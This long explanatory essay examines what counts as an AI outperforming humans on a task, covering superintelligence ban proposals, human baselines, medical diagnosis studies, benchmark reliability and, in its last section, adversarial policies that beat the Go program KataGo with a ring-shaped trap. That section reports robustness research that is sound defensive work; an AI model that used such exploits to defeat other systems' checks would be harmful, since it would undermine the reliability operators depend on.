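# What counts as an AI outperforming humans on a single task

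## What the prohibition proposals say and what a comparison on one task involves

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would be far better than people at nearly every kind of mental work. Several leading AI companies have said they intend to build it, and since 2025 campaigners and legislators have proposed prohibiting it or putting it under government oversight. Any such proposal needs a way to tell when an AI has passed human ability. That depends on what counts as outperforming people on a single task, which the proposals do not define.

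The best-known proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released on 22 October 2025. It now has more than 71,000 signatures. Its two-line call is for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. Neither line defines superintelligence. The definition comes from a paragraph of context above the call, which describes the companies' goal as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, gives only the two lines as the full statement. Journalists added their own definitions. For example, Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI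 Superintelligence Ban* (2025) explained the term as AI "vastly more capable than humans", which is a higher bar than "significantly".

Much of this vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has defined superintelligence in several ways. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". In a lecture, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes another version, "greatly outperform the best current human minds", and says Bostrom concedes it is vague. The wording that most people now repeat, which Wikipedia quotes, drops the comparison with the best minds and describes a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters.

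American legislators chose a lower bar. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines artificial superintelligence by three characteristics that a system must have, or be easy to modify to have. The system can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, can potentially alter itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control, and can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". The bill would create a federal testing programme but would not ban superintelligence outright. It was still before a Senate committee in March 2026, when Senator Blackburn became a cosponsor, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). A later bill, which Sanders and Casar summarise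 in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban superintelligence and keeps the phrase "match or exceed".

These wordings require different margins between AI and human performance on a task. Suppose an AI and the best radiologist alive each diagnose 90 of the same 100 scans correctly. The tie satisfies "match or exceed" but fails the Statement's test and all of Bostrom's. If the AI gets 91, it has exceeded the radiologist, but few people would call a lead of one scan significant, and fewer would call it great. *Superintelligent*, a 2016 encyclopedia entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a finer scale for performance within one domain: subhuman, par-human (about as good as most people), weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman and optimal. A weakly superhuman system beats everyone most of the time and most people all of the time. A strongly superhuman one is "better than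 all humans by a significant margin". S. 2938 begins to apply at about par-human, and the Statement, read literally, at strongly superhuman.

Yudkowsky's top grade, "optimal", covers tasks on which nobody can do better. For example, a careful adult already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine will ever significantly outperform people at it. No AI could therefore meet a definition that required a wide margin on every task. The Statement's "essentially all" allows for such exceptions. How many tasks an AI must win and which tasks count as cognitive are separate questions from what it means to win one.

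### The parts of a comparison

A task, in the sense that matters here, is a defined kind of problem together with a population of cases and a rule for scoring answers. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, puts this in symbols. A task *M* consists of cases *μ*; if the task is finding a way through mazes, each case is one maze with its own width, height and walls. A distribution *p* gives the frequency with which each case comes up. A system *π* responds to a case, and the scoring rule turns the response into a number, *R*(*π*, *μ*). Because an AI may answer the same question differently on different attempts, Burden defines performance as the expected score:

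*ψ*(*π*, *μ*) = E[*R*(*π*, *μ*)]

If *h* stands for a group of people who attempt the same cases, the simplest margin is the average of *ψ*(*π*, *μ*) − *ψ*(*h*, *μ*) over all cases, with each case weighted by *p*. Whoever runs the comparison has to fix every term, and each choice can change the result. The average doesn't show how success is spread across cases, so a system that solves every maze half the time can have the same average as one that always solves half the mazes.

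A small radiology test illustrates these decisions. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) asked radiologists and general-purpose AI models to name the diagnosis from a single image. Its population of cases was 50 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, which two experienced radiologists picked from submissions by colleagues at several institutions. They kept only difficult cases with one unambiguous answer that a reader could derive from the image alone. The team chose hard cases because the public image collections that developers often cite contain mostly common conditions with clear signs. The two sets of cases make different tasks, so an AI could do well on those collections and badly on RadLE without contradiction.

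The scoring rule gave one point for an exact diagnosis, half a point for a partly correct one and nothing for a wrong one, so a wild guess scored no worse than an admission of ignorance. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the same laboratory's second version of the test, which had 200 cases and changed this rule. Readers rated their confidence from 0 to 4. A confident wrong answer lost as many points as a confident right answer earned, and "I don't know" scored zero. On plain accuracy the strongest model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, came close to the radiologists. On the confidence-weighted score the radiologists led clearly, scoring 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 against 758 for the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

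A comparison also depends on the test conditions, which include the time, money, tools and number of attempts each side gets. A person working from memory and an AI that can search the web are not really taking the same test. In the first RadLE test, every model received the same written instruction and had to reply with a diagnosis on one line. Each model attempted the cases three times, and the team averaged the scores. Eight people read the same images. Neither side had the patient's history or laboratory results, which suits a controlled test, but a hospital doctor can look them up. Such conditions often go unreported, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI on chemical and biological tasks, asks developers to state what resources the human participants could use and how the human test differed from the AI's.

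Finally, "significantly" can describe the difference in two senses. In everyday English, a significant lead is a large one, but a statistically significant difference is only one that is unlikely to be due to chance. With enough cases, even a tiny difference will be statistically significant, while a fairly large one may not be if there are few cases. The radiologists in the first RadLE test averaged 83% on 50 images, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 75% to 90%. An AI that scored 86% on the same images would have a higher average, but nobody could be confident that it was better.

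### Which people the AI has to beat

The human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task. The group may be a sample of typical adults or professionals or, at the extreme, the best person alive. RadLE had two baselines, one from four trainees and one from four board-certified radiologists. In the summer of 2025 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 30%, below the trainees' 45% and the radiologists' 83%. Datta and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) that Google's new model had reached 51% by November. That was above the trainees' score but 32 points below the radiologists', so whether the model outperformed humans depends on which group is the baseline. Even the summer's models would probably have outscored members of the public, who cannot read an MRI scan.

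Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, concludes that there is no such thing as "human level" because people differ so much in their ability at any kind of mental work. Published definitions rarely specify which humans an AI is compared with. METR's *AGI*, an overview by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes OpenAI's charter, which refers only to systems that "outperform humans" at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind's scale is more exact, ranging from matching unskilled people to outperforming 100% of skilled ones.

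"All humans", in the Statement, must at least include the best person at each task, which makes the baseline demanding and hard to measure. The average score of four radiologists is lower than the best score among them, unless they all tie, and the best of the four is very unlikely to be the best in the world. For most occupations, nobody knows who the best person is. A test can establish that an AI beat everyone who took part, but it takes an inference to conclude that the AI would beat everyone alive. That inference is stronger when the participants are many and carefully chosen. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited, which readers need to know to judge the inference.

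Some definitions require an AI to do better than groups of people, not just any individual. Aguirre reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform the collective expertise of whole communities of specialists. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom compared the AI with single brains, and denied that companies or the scientific community count as superintelligences, partly because they do many things worse than one person. The gap between the two baselines is wide in any field where people check each other's work. In British breast screening, for instance, two people read each mammogram and a panel settles disagreements, so an AI might outperform one reader but not the two readers and panel together.

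### When the criteria agree and when they do not

In chess these choices hardly matter. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the best engines now have ratings several hundred points above any person's. They outscore any group of human players on average, and they do so consistently, since a top engine at full strength practically never loses a normal game to a human. A free program on a phone finds its moves in seconds. Burden imagines a Deep Blue that could defeat the champion yet lose to an amateur, and asks whether such a system would be "good at chess". Modern engines do not raise that question, because judging them by average score, consistency, speed or cost leads to the same verdict.

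Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system on scans of 115,973 British women from 2015 and 2016. They compared its decisions with those of the first human reader and judged both against the cancers found over the following 39 months. They also ran the system silently alongside the normal service at 12 London sites, which produced the times in the last row.

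| Measure | AI | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as a share of all cancers | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Women called back for further tests | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 9.33 | 7.54 |
| Typical time from scan to finished reading | 17.7 minutes | 2.08 days |

For every 1,000 women, the AI would find nearly two more cancers and call back about ten more women, roughly eight of whom would turn out to be healthy. Most people would probably accept that trade-off, but the figures alone don't determine which is better. Among women attending for the first time, there was no trade-off, because the AI called back fewer women (7.1% against the reader's 11.8%) and had a slightly higher detection rate. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. On these two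 measures, the AI dominated the reader among first-time attendees but not across the whole population.

*What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of prostate scans in which results also differed between places. At one fixed setting, an AI system found about 26% more high-grade cancers than radiologists in one screening population, but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In another population, it found a similar number of cancers with over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies.

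An average can also hide differences between sites and machines, which can make it a poor guide to how well a system will perform at a particular clinic. When Kelly and colleagues moved from the old scans to the live sites, the AI at first called back 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, at least twice the human rate at each, and the team had to reset the threshold at which it raised an alarm. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested a different product on 22,673 Swiss mammograms with one threshold for all machines. It missed 2 of 62 cancers on scans from a Siemens machine and 12 of 33 on scans from a Philips one. The screening programme's radiologists had already found these cancers, so the AI could at best match them. It also flagged 10 of 15 other cancers that emerged within a year of a mammogram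 the radiologists had passed as clear.

The AI is much faster, though the scan must spend much of the human reader's two days in a queue. Kelly and colleagues also estimated that replacing the second human reader with the AI would cut total reading time by about 32%, even after the extra work of settling more disagreements. A health service short of radiologists might choose the AI for that saving even if it were no more accurate.

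People disagree about which of these considerations defines "outperform". Some compare averages, whether mean accuracy, the share of cases answered correctly, or the share of direct comparisons in which judges prefer the AI's work. Others put reliability first, meaning how consistently a system succeeds on repeated attempts and on close variants of a case, and how often it makes its most harmful errors. A third view compares how much each side gets done for the time and money it spends. The literature on superintelligence accommodates all three views. Aguirre writes that a system might surpass people in "generality, quality, speed, and/or other measures". *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, describes one form of superintelligence that thinks faster than people, one that combines many smaller intellects, and one that can do intellectual work people cannot do in practice.

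Choosing one of these criteria would still not settle how large a lead must be to count as "significantly" outperforming humans. Because the Statement refers to nearly all cognitive tasks, anyone applying it would also need a way to compare the size of leads on different tasks, such as a ten-point lead in finding tumours and a lead of several hundred rating points at chess.

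## The view that the better average wins

The simplest view is that an AI outperforms people on a task if its average score is higher than theirs on the same cases. This is also the usual rule in AI research. *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes a convention in which researchers consider a problem solved once the best system, working alone, surpasses a human baseline. The average is usually mean accuracy on tasks with right answers, and win rate on tasks where many different answers could be good, such as writing a legal brief.

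The argument for averages is clearest when someone uses a system many times and every mistake costs about the same. Suppose a post office has ten million letters to sort. Human sorters misread 2% of the addresses, a machine misreads 1%, and redirecting a letter costs the same whichever letter it is. The machine will make about 100,000 fewer mistakes, and the post office has no reason to care which letters they are. In general, if a system with mean accuracy *a* handles *N* cases and each error costs *c*, the expected cost of its errors is

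*N* × (1 − *a*) × *c*

Whatever the values of *N* and *c*, the system with the higher accuracy has the lower cost.

The argument also applies to someone who will use the system only once. A patient who doesn't yet know whether their case is easy or hard has the best chance of a correct diagnosis from whichever diagnostician is right most often about patients like them. If accuracy differs between groups, as it did between mammography machines in the Swiss study, the patient can use the average for their own group.

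Measuring an average also takes fairly few cases. If a system's accuracy is *a*, the standard error of its measured accuracy on *n* independent cases is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*), which is roughly how much the measurement typically differs from *a*. For a system that is right 83% of the time, a test of 300 cases will usually give a result within about four percentage points of the truth. That is enough to detect a lead of ten or twenty points, but not a lead of one point.

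### Scored tests and the MAI-DxO study

In October 2026, Microsoft announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that *Science* had published the company's study of MAI-DxO, an AI system for diagnosis. The system uses a language model to simulate a panel of doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which one model plays five roles, including a doctor who keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one who chooses tests, and one who argues against the leading diagnosis.

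The study is a good example of a scored test because it simulates more of a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam. As Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain in *SDBench*, the web page for the test, each case begins with a short summary that does not give away the diagnosis. One summary describes a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and bleeding around her tonsils. The doctor or AI then asks questions and orders tests. A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If the file has no result for a test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible one, since "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant.

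When the doctor or AI gives a final diagnosis, a third model, the judge, compares it with the published answer and grades it from 1 to 5. A 4 means the core disease is right and treatment would be largely unchanged, so grades of 4 and 5 count as correct. Mean accuracy is the share of cases graded correct.

A test needs checking when language models supply the evidence and mark the answers. For the 2025 version, physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which leaked the diagnosis. Physicians also graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge about five, four of which they thought it had marked too strictly.

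EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right 36% of the time when they could consult textbooks and online references, and 22% of the time without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

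Leads of 47 and 33 points are too large to be due to chance, so anyone who judges by averages should conclude that MAI-DxO outperformed these physicians on this task. But the size of the lead depends on whether the physicians had references. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) described the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians, which matches the result against physicians with references. The system was nearly four times as accurate as those without them.

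The lead also depends on who the physicians were. The 21 in the 2025 version were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and in practice they might have referred many of these patients to specialists. The best got 41% right, about twice the average of 20%. Nori and colleagues write that nobody could expect one doctor to master the full range of cases, and ask whether the right comparison is with a whole hospital team. The 2026 study included no specialist teams, so it does not answer that question.

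Both sides also worked entirely through text. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports on a different text-only study, whose researchers point out that doctors normally use images, sounds and nonverbal cues as well. A text-only test may therefore leave out part of what doctors are good at, though it is still a fair test of diagnosis from text.

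### Blind comparisons and GDPval

Most professional work has no answer key. To compare AI with people on such work, researchers can ask experts which of two finished pieces is better without telling them who made each one. The best-known test of this kind is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the professionals who wrote them have an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks include legal briefs, engineering drawings and nursing care plans.

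For each comparison, a professional writes a request based on real work and attaches any files it needs. A professional then produces the finished piece, and an AI model produces its own version from the same request and files. Another expert from the same occupation compares the two unlabeled pieces and picks the better one or calls a tie. OpenAI then adds up the verdicts from many experts across many tasks.

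The win rate calculated from the verdicts depends on how ties are counted. Suppose an AI wins 45 of 100 comparisons, ties 15 and loses 40. Its win rate is 45% if only outright wins count, 60% if ties count as successes and 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win. OpenAI's headline figure is the share of comparisons won or tied. By that measure, two equally good professionals who tied a fifth of the time would each score 60%, not 50%.

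When GDPval came out, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied about 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Judges preferred GPT-5.2's work in 49.8% of comparisons, called a tie in about 21%, and preferred the human's work in about 29%. Ties matter for the legal definitions because the Senate bill's "match or exceed" covers both wins and ties, while a tie is not evidence that an AI "outperforms" anyone.

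A win rate also leaves out how much better the winning piece was. Suppose judges could mark reports out of ten. An AI gets 7 for every report, and a human gets 6 for seven reports and 10 for the other three. The AI wins 70% of the comparisons, but the human has the higher average mark, 7.2 against 7. A client who wants a dependable report might choose the AI, while one who needs an occasional brilliant report would do better with the human.

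### What happened to earlier claims of superhuman accuracy

Researchers have announced several AI victories over people that looked much weaker after others examined how human performance was measured. An early example is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that AI systems had to sort into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as right if the correct category was among the system's five guesses. In 2015 a Microsoft team announced that its system had surpassed human performance, with an error rate of 4.94% against a human rate of 5.1%. The human rate came from one person, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who had practised on the categories and then labelled 1,500 images. A second person, who labelled fewer images, got about 12% wrong.

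In 2020, Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues tested five trained people on ImageNet, using a corrected answer key that allowed for photographs showing more than one thing. Only the newest models matched the best of the five, which suggests that the 2015 announcement was about five years early. In the object categories, people were still about four percentage points more accurate than the best model. On a fresh set of similar photographs, every model did worse, while the people did as well as before.

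Similar claims about reading followed. SuperGLUE is a collection of ten language tests, and SQuAD asks questions about passages from Wikipedia. By the early 2020s, specialised AI systems had overtaken the human baseline, which ranked eighth on SuperGLUE's leaderboard and thirtieth on SQuAD 2.0's. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined where the human scores came from in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*

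The people and the AI systems had mostly answered different sets of questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the systems took the full test, while the people answered a random sample of 100 questions, about 3% of the test. A random sample that small gives an unbiased but imprecise score. People scored 89% and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%. With only 100 human answers, that gap could easily be due to chance.

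Other faults probably did favour the machines. The workers who set the human baseline for ReCoRD, another of the ten tests, earned an average of $3.60 an hour, which gave them little reason to take care. Some of the official answers were wrong or inconsistent. In a question about what affects the motion of an object, "mass of the object" was marked correct and "the object's mass" incorrect. In another, the passage described shower gel as perfectly acceptable for washing hair, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it was "true".

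A careful reader would lose marks on both questions. An AI trained on thousands of examples from the same source can learn patterns in the answers, including mistaken ones, and gain marks that have nothing to do with reading. Declerck and colleagues cite a study of a question-answering model that scored 76% when the test repeated material from its training data, but below 2% when both the question and the answer were new to it.

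"What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?" found no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, and no proof that people were still better. That conclusion applies only to the systems of 2023, but it shows that a lead of several points on a public leaderboard may come from measuring human performance poorly.

In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and found that researchers generally had not measured or documented human performance well enough to support claims that AI had surpassed it. In their checklist, they ask researchers to recruit enough participants, state which population those participants represent, and give people and AI the same questions and comparable instructions. Researchers should also report the uncertainty in both scores and describe how they chose, trained and paid the participants.

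### The average of which people?

Even a careful test can yield several human scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found this in 2025 when it held a contest to set a human baseline for FrontierMath, its collection of 300 hard mathematics problems. About forty people, a mix of strong undergraduates and specialists, formed eight teams and had four and a half hours to work on a set of 23 problems from the collection. They could search the internet and write code but could not use generative AI. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading system on FrontierMath, attempted the same problems.

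| How the score is counted | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Average human team | 19% |
| o4-mini | 22% |
| Best human team | 26% |
| Problems that at least one team solved | 35% |

The AI beat the average team, lost to the best team by one problem, and was well behind the eight teams combined. At least one team solved each problem that the AI solved. The scores are imprecise because there were only 23 problems. The AI's five correct answers are compatible with a true success rate of about 10% to 42%.

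Epoch AI considers the average too harsh on people, because no team had a specialist in all four advanced subjects. It considers the combined score too generous, because people get eight attempts at each problem and the AI gets one. Comparing the combined score with the AI's would be fairer if the AI also had eight attempts. How much this would raise the AI's score depends on whether its attempts succeed on different problems. If the teams' successes had been independent and the problems equally hard, eight teams averaging 19% would together have solved about 80% of the problems. They solved 35%, so different teams must have solved many of the same ones.

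The choice of problems affects the average too. Research-level problems made up 70% of the contest but 40% of the full collection. When Epoch AI adjusted for this, the average team's estimated score on the full collection rose to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini about 37%, although its actual score on the full collection was 19%. The easier problems in the contest were probably easier than those in the rest of the collection, so the adjusted human scores may also be too high.

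AI systems have advanced far beyond o4-mini, and Epoch AI expected them to pass the human range of 30% to 50% by the end of 2025. The human score to beat would still be ambiguous for any model that scored between the average team's score and the combined score. A test of whether an AI outperforms "all humans" would need to use at least the best team's score, and arguably the combined score.

### What better baselines can repair

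People who favour averages can reply that these are all faults in how human performance is measured, and that researchers know how to correct them. Declerck and colleagues recommend training participants and paying them properly, replacing old questions with new ones, and publishing each person's answers so that others can recalculate the human score. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving people and AI the same instructions, answer format and tools. They would also replace the single human average with a distribution, by testing a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school and reporting the percentage of them that the AI outperforms.

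Reporting the distribution of human scores addresses much of the FrontierMath problem, because readers can see whether an AI has beaten half the participants or 99% of them. It helps less with claims about "all humans". Burnell and colleagues note that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability, and that the uncertainty in the top score is difficult to estimate.

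Microsoft's study shows that a better baseline can change a result without reversing it. The physicians in the 2025 version could not use search engines because they might have found the answers in the published cases online, but this restriction made the test less like medical practice. In the 2026 results, access to references raised the physicians' score on the difficult cases from 22% to 36% and cut the AI's lead from 61 points to 47. A lead that remains after such a correction is much better evidence than the narrow leads on ImageNet and BoolQ.

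Another objection to comparing an AI alone with a person alone comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who point out that people often work with AI. They cite research in which making a system more accurate on its own made the human and AI together perform worse, because people found the system harder to predict. This is a good reason to test human-AI teams before a hospital or company adopts a system. It does not count against using averages to define superintelligence, because the definitions compare AI with people working without AI. Kulveit and colleagues would still use stand-alone tests to measure what an AI can do by itself.

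Mean accuracy treats all errors alike, and better baselines cannot fix this. The judge in Microsoft's test gives a 3 to a diagnosis that identifies the right general type of disease but makes a major error about, say, its cause. It gives a 1 to a diagnosis that would probably lead to harmful care, but both count as wrong. On the difficult cases, MAI-DxO was wrong about 17 times in 100 and the physicians with references about 64 times. If all the AI's errors were 1s and all the physicians' were 3s, the physicians would do less harm overall as long as a 1 was more than about 3.8 times as bad as a 3. The real errors are unlikely to divide so neatly, but the accuracy figures alone cannot rule this out.

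Every patient in the 2025 version had an illness, usually a serious one, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the AI or the physicians would diagnose disease in a healthy person. Such misdiagnoses could lead to a lot of needless treatment in ordinary practice, where many patients have nothing serious wrong with them.

The natural response is to weight each kind of error by its severity before averaging. The second version of the radiology test did something similar by deducting points for confident mistakes, and the radiologists' narrow lead became a clear one. But a weighted average is no longer simple, because someone has to decide how many minor errors are as bad as one harmful treatment, and reasonable people will disagree. A weighted average may also require far more test cases. If an AI makes an error once in 10,000 cases and that error is 10,000 times as harmful as an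 ordinary one, it adds as much expected harm as an ordinary error in every case. A test of 300 cases would have about a 97% chance of missing it.

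## The view that reliability and the worst failures decide

Some people would not accept a higher average, even a carefully measured one, as proof that an AI outperforms humans. On this view, a system has not outperformed people at a task if it fails in cases that people would get right.

An AI that makes fewer mistakes than pharmacists do when reading handwritten prescriptions could still be a bad replacement for them. It might read the same prescription correctly in the morning and wrongly in the afternoon. It might read "10 mg" correctly but misread it when the doctor leaves out the space. A forger might discover a style of writing that fools it every time. And once in 100,000 prescriptions, it might approve a lethal dose that any pharmacist would have questioned.

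The afternoon misreading and the missing space are failures of reliability. The forger and the lethal dose count towards the worst-case failure rate, which is how often a system fails on the cases hardest for it or makes the most harmful kind of error. The two kinds of failure need separate tests. For example, a system that always misreads one doctor's handwriting is consistent, so repeating the question would never expose the problem.

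### Success on every try

Let *p* be the probability that a system succeeds on one try at a case. If its tries are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next, the probability that it succeeds on all of *k* tries is

*p*^*k*

and the probability that it succeeds on at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A system that is right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of getting ten tries in a row right, and a nearly 100% chance of getting at least one of the ten right.

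How reliable an AI must be depends on the work. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can throw away nine failed attempts and keep the one that works. A company that lets an AI pay its invoices needs every payment to be right. Long jobs in which every step must succeed also require high reliability. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on single questions can still fail most multi-step tasks. At 97% per step, a job with 23 steps is more likely to fail than succeed, unless the system corrects its own mistakes. METR's best-known measurements of AI ability use success levels of 50% and 80%, which would be far too low for paying invoices.

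In practice, tries are often not independent. A system that lacks a piece of knowledge will probably fail every time it needs it, and one that has the knowledge will probably succeed every time. Two systems with the same average can therefore differ greatly in reliability:

| System | Right on one try | Right on all ten tries | Right at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 95% chance on every question | 95% | 60% | nearly 100% |
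| Always right on 95% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, measured this difference in more than twenty language models, many of them small. They asked each question in at least five wordings with the same meaning and recorded the share of wordings that a model answered correctly. If *A* is that share for one question, the model's chance of answering all of *k* randomly chosen wordings correctly is the average of *A*^*k* over all questions. For two wordings, this chance and the chance of answering at least one correctly add up to twice the model's average score. So if two models have the same average score, the one more likely to answer both wordings correctly is less likely to answer at least one correctly.

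This trade-off was common. The team found 118 pairs of models whose averages were within two points of each other. In about half of these pairs, one model was better at getting all five wordings right and the other was better at getting at least one right. In an extreme case, two of Meta's older models had almost identical averages on a test of general knowledge, but the earlier model scored 10 points higher when all five answers had to be right and 9.3 points lower when one was enough.

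Rewording a question also exposed more inconsistency than repeating it word for word. On a test of common misconceptions, two answers from the model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. A test that only repeats its questions will therefore overstate how reliable a system is for people who phrase things in their own way.

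AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with software tools, have similar trouble with small changes. *AgentPerturb* (2026) gave ten leading models ordinary tasks and then altered one thing in each task. Every model did worse on the altered tasks. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64% on one set of unaltered tasks, but Qwen3.8-Max's score fell almost three times as much when the tasks changed.

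### Humanity's First Exam

The most direct test of reliability in the newest models is Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One is how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) arranges the questions in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers.

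The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, and they scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. But they averaged 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%, when they had to get all 16 answers right. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

These results also show that a model's answers within a family are far from independent. Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If its 16 answers in each family had been independent and equally likely to be right, it would have passed about 70% of families, but it passed 92.4%. Its mistakes must therefore cluster in a few hard families. Many of those probably depend on vision, since visual errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models. The most common visual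 errors were misjudged positions, directions and paths, followed by miscounted objects.

For someone who judges by reliability, the exam is good evidence that a model can have an impressive average and still fail questions that seem trivial. But the team built it to find such failures, keeping an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The failure rates therefore apply to questions that AI tends to have trouble with, and would be lower on a random sample of everyday questions.

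### Opponents who look for weaknesses

An average score weights each case by how often it comes up, but in a game, a fraud or a cyberattack, an opponent partly controls which cases come up. A weakness that would affect one ordinary game in a million can decide every game against someone who knows how to exploit it. The relevant measure against such an opponent is therefore the system's lowest score on any case the opponent can bring about.

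The board game Go is the clearest example. Players take turns placing stones, and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is well beyond human level in ordinary play. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one with a head start of two stones, though most observers had expected Shin to lose even with that advantage, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

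*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a trained opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo on equal terms. The opponent practised against a frozen copy of the program, learned from its own moves, and consulted KataGo's network to predict the replies. It learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, without becoming good at Go. KataGo does not detect the danger to the ring until it is too late to save it. Human experts have used this trick to beat top programs without a computer's help. The research project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports the same weakness in other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

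The defence against the ring is easy to explain to a novice, so it seemed likely that a program could learn it too. KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to its training in December 2022, and later versions defended well against the original opponent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new opponents against the improved versions. They also built their own defence by alternately training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds.

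The table combines their results with figures from the project's web pages *Adversarial policies in Go* and *Iterated adversarial training*. The amount of search is roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level when it examines about 64 positions or more.

| Version of KataGo | Attack | Amount of search | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
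| December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Long ring, from a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Long ring, from a newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Small ring, from the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

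The defences worked against known attacks and made new ones harder, especially when KataGo searched more, but none of them stopped a new attacker. The attacker that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into training the defender. People find the different rings about equally easy to handle, but what KataGo learned about one shape did not transfer reliably to others.

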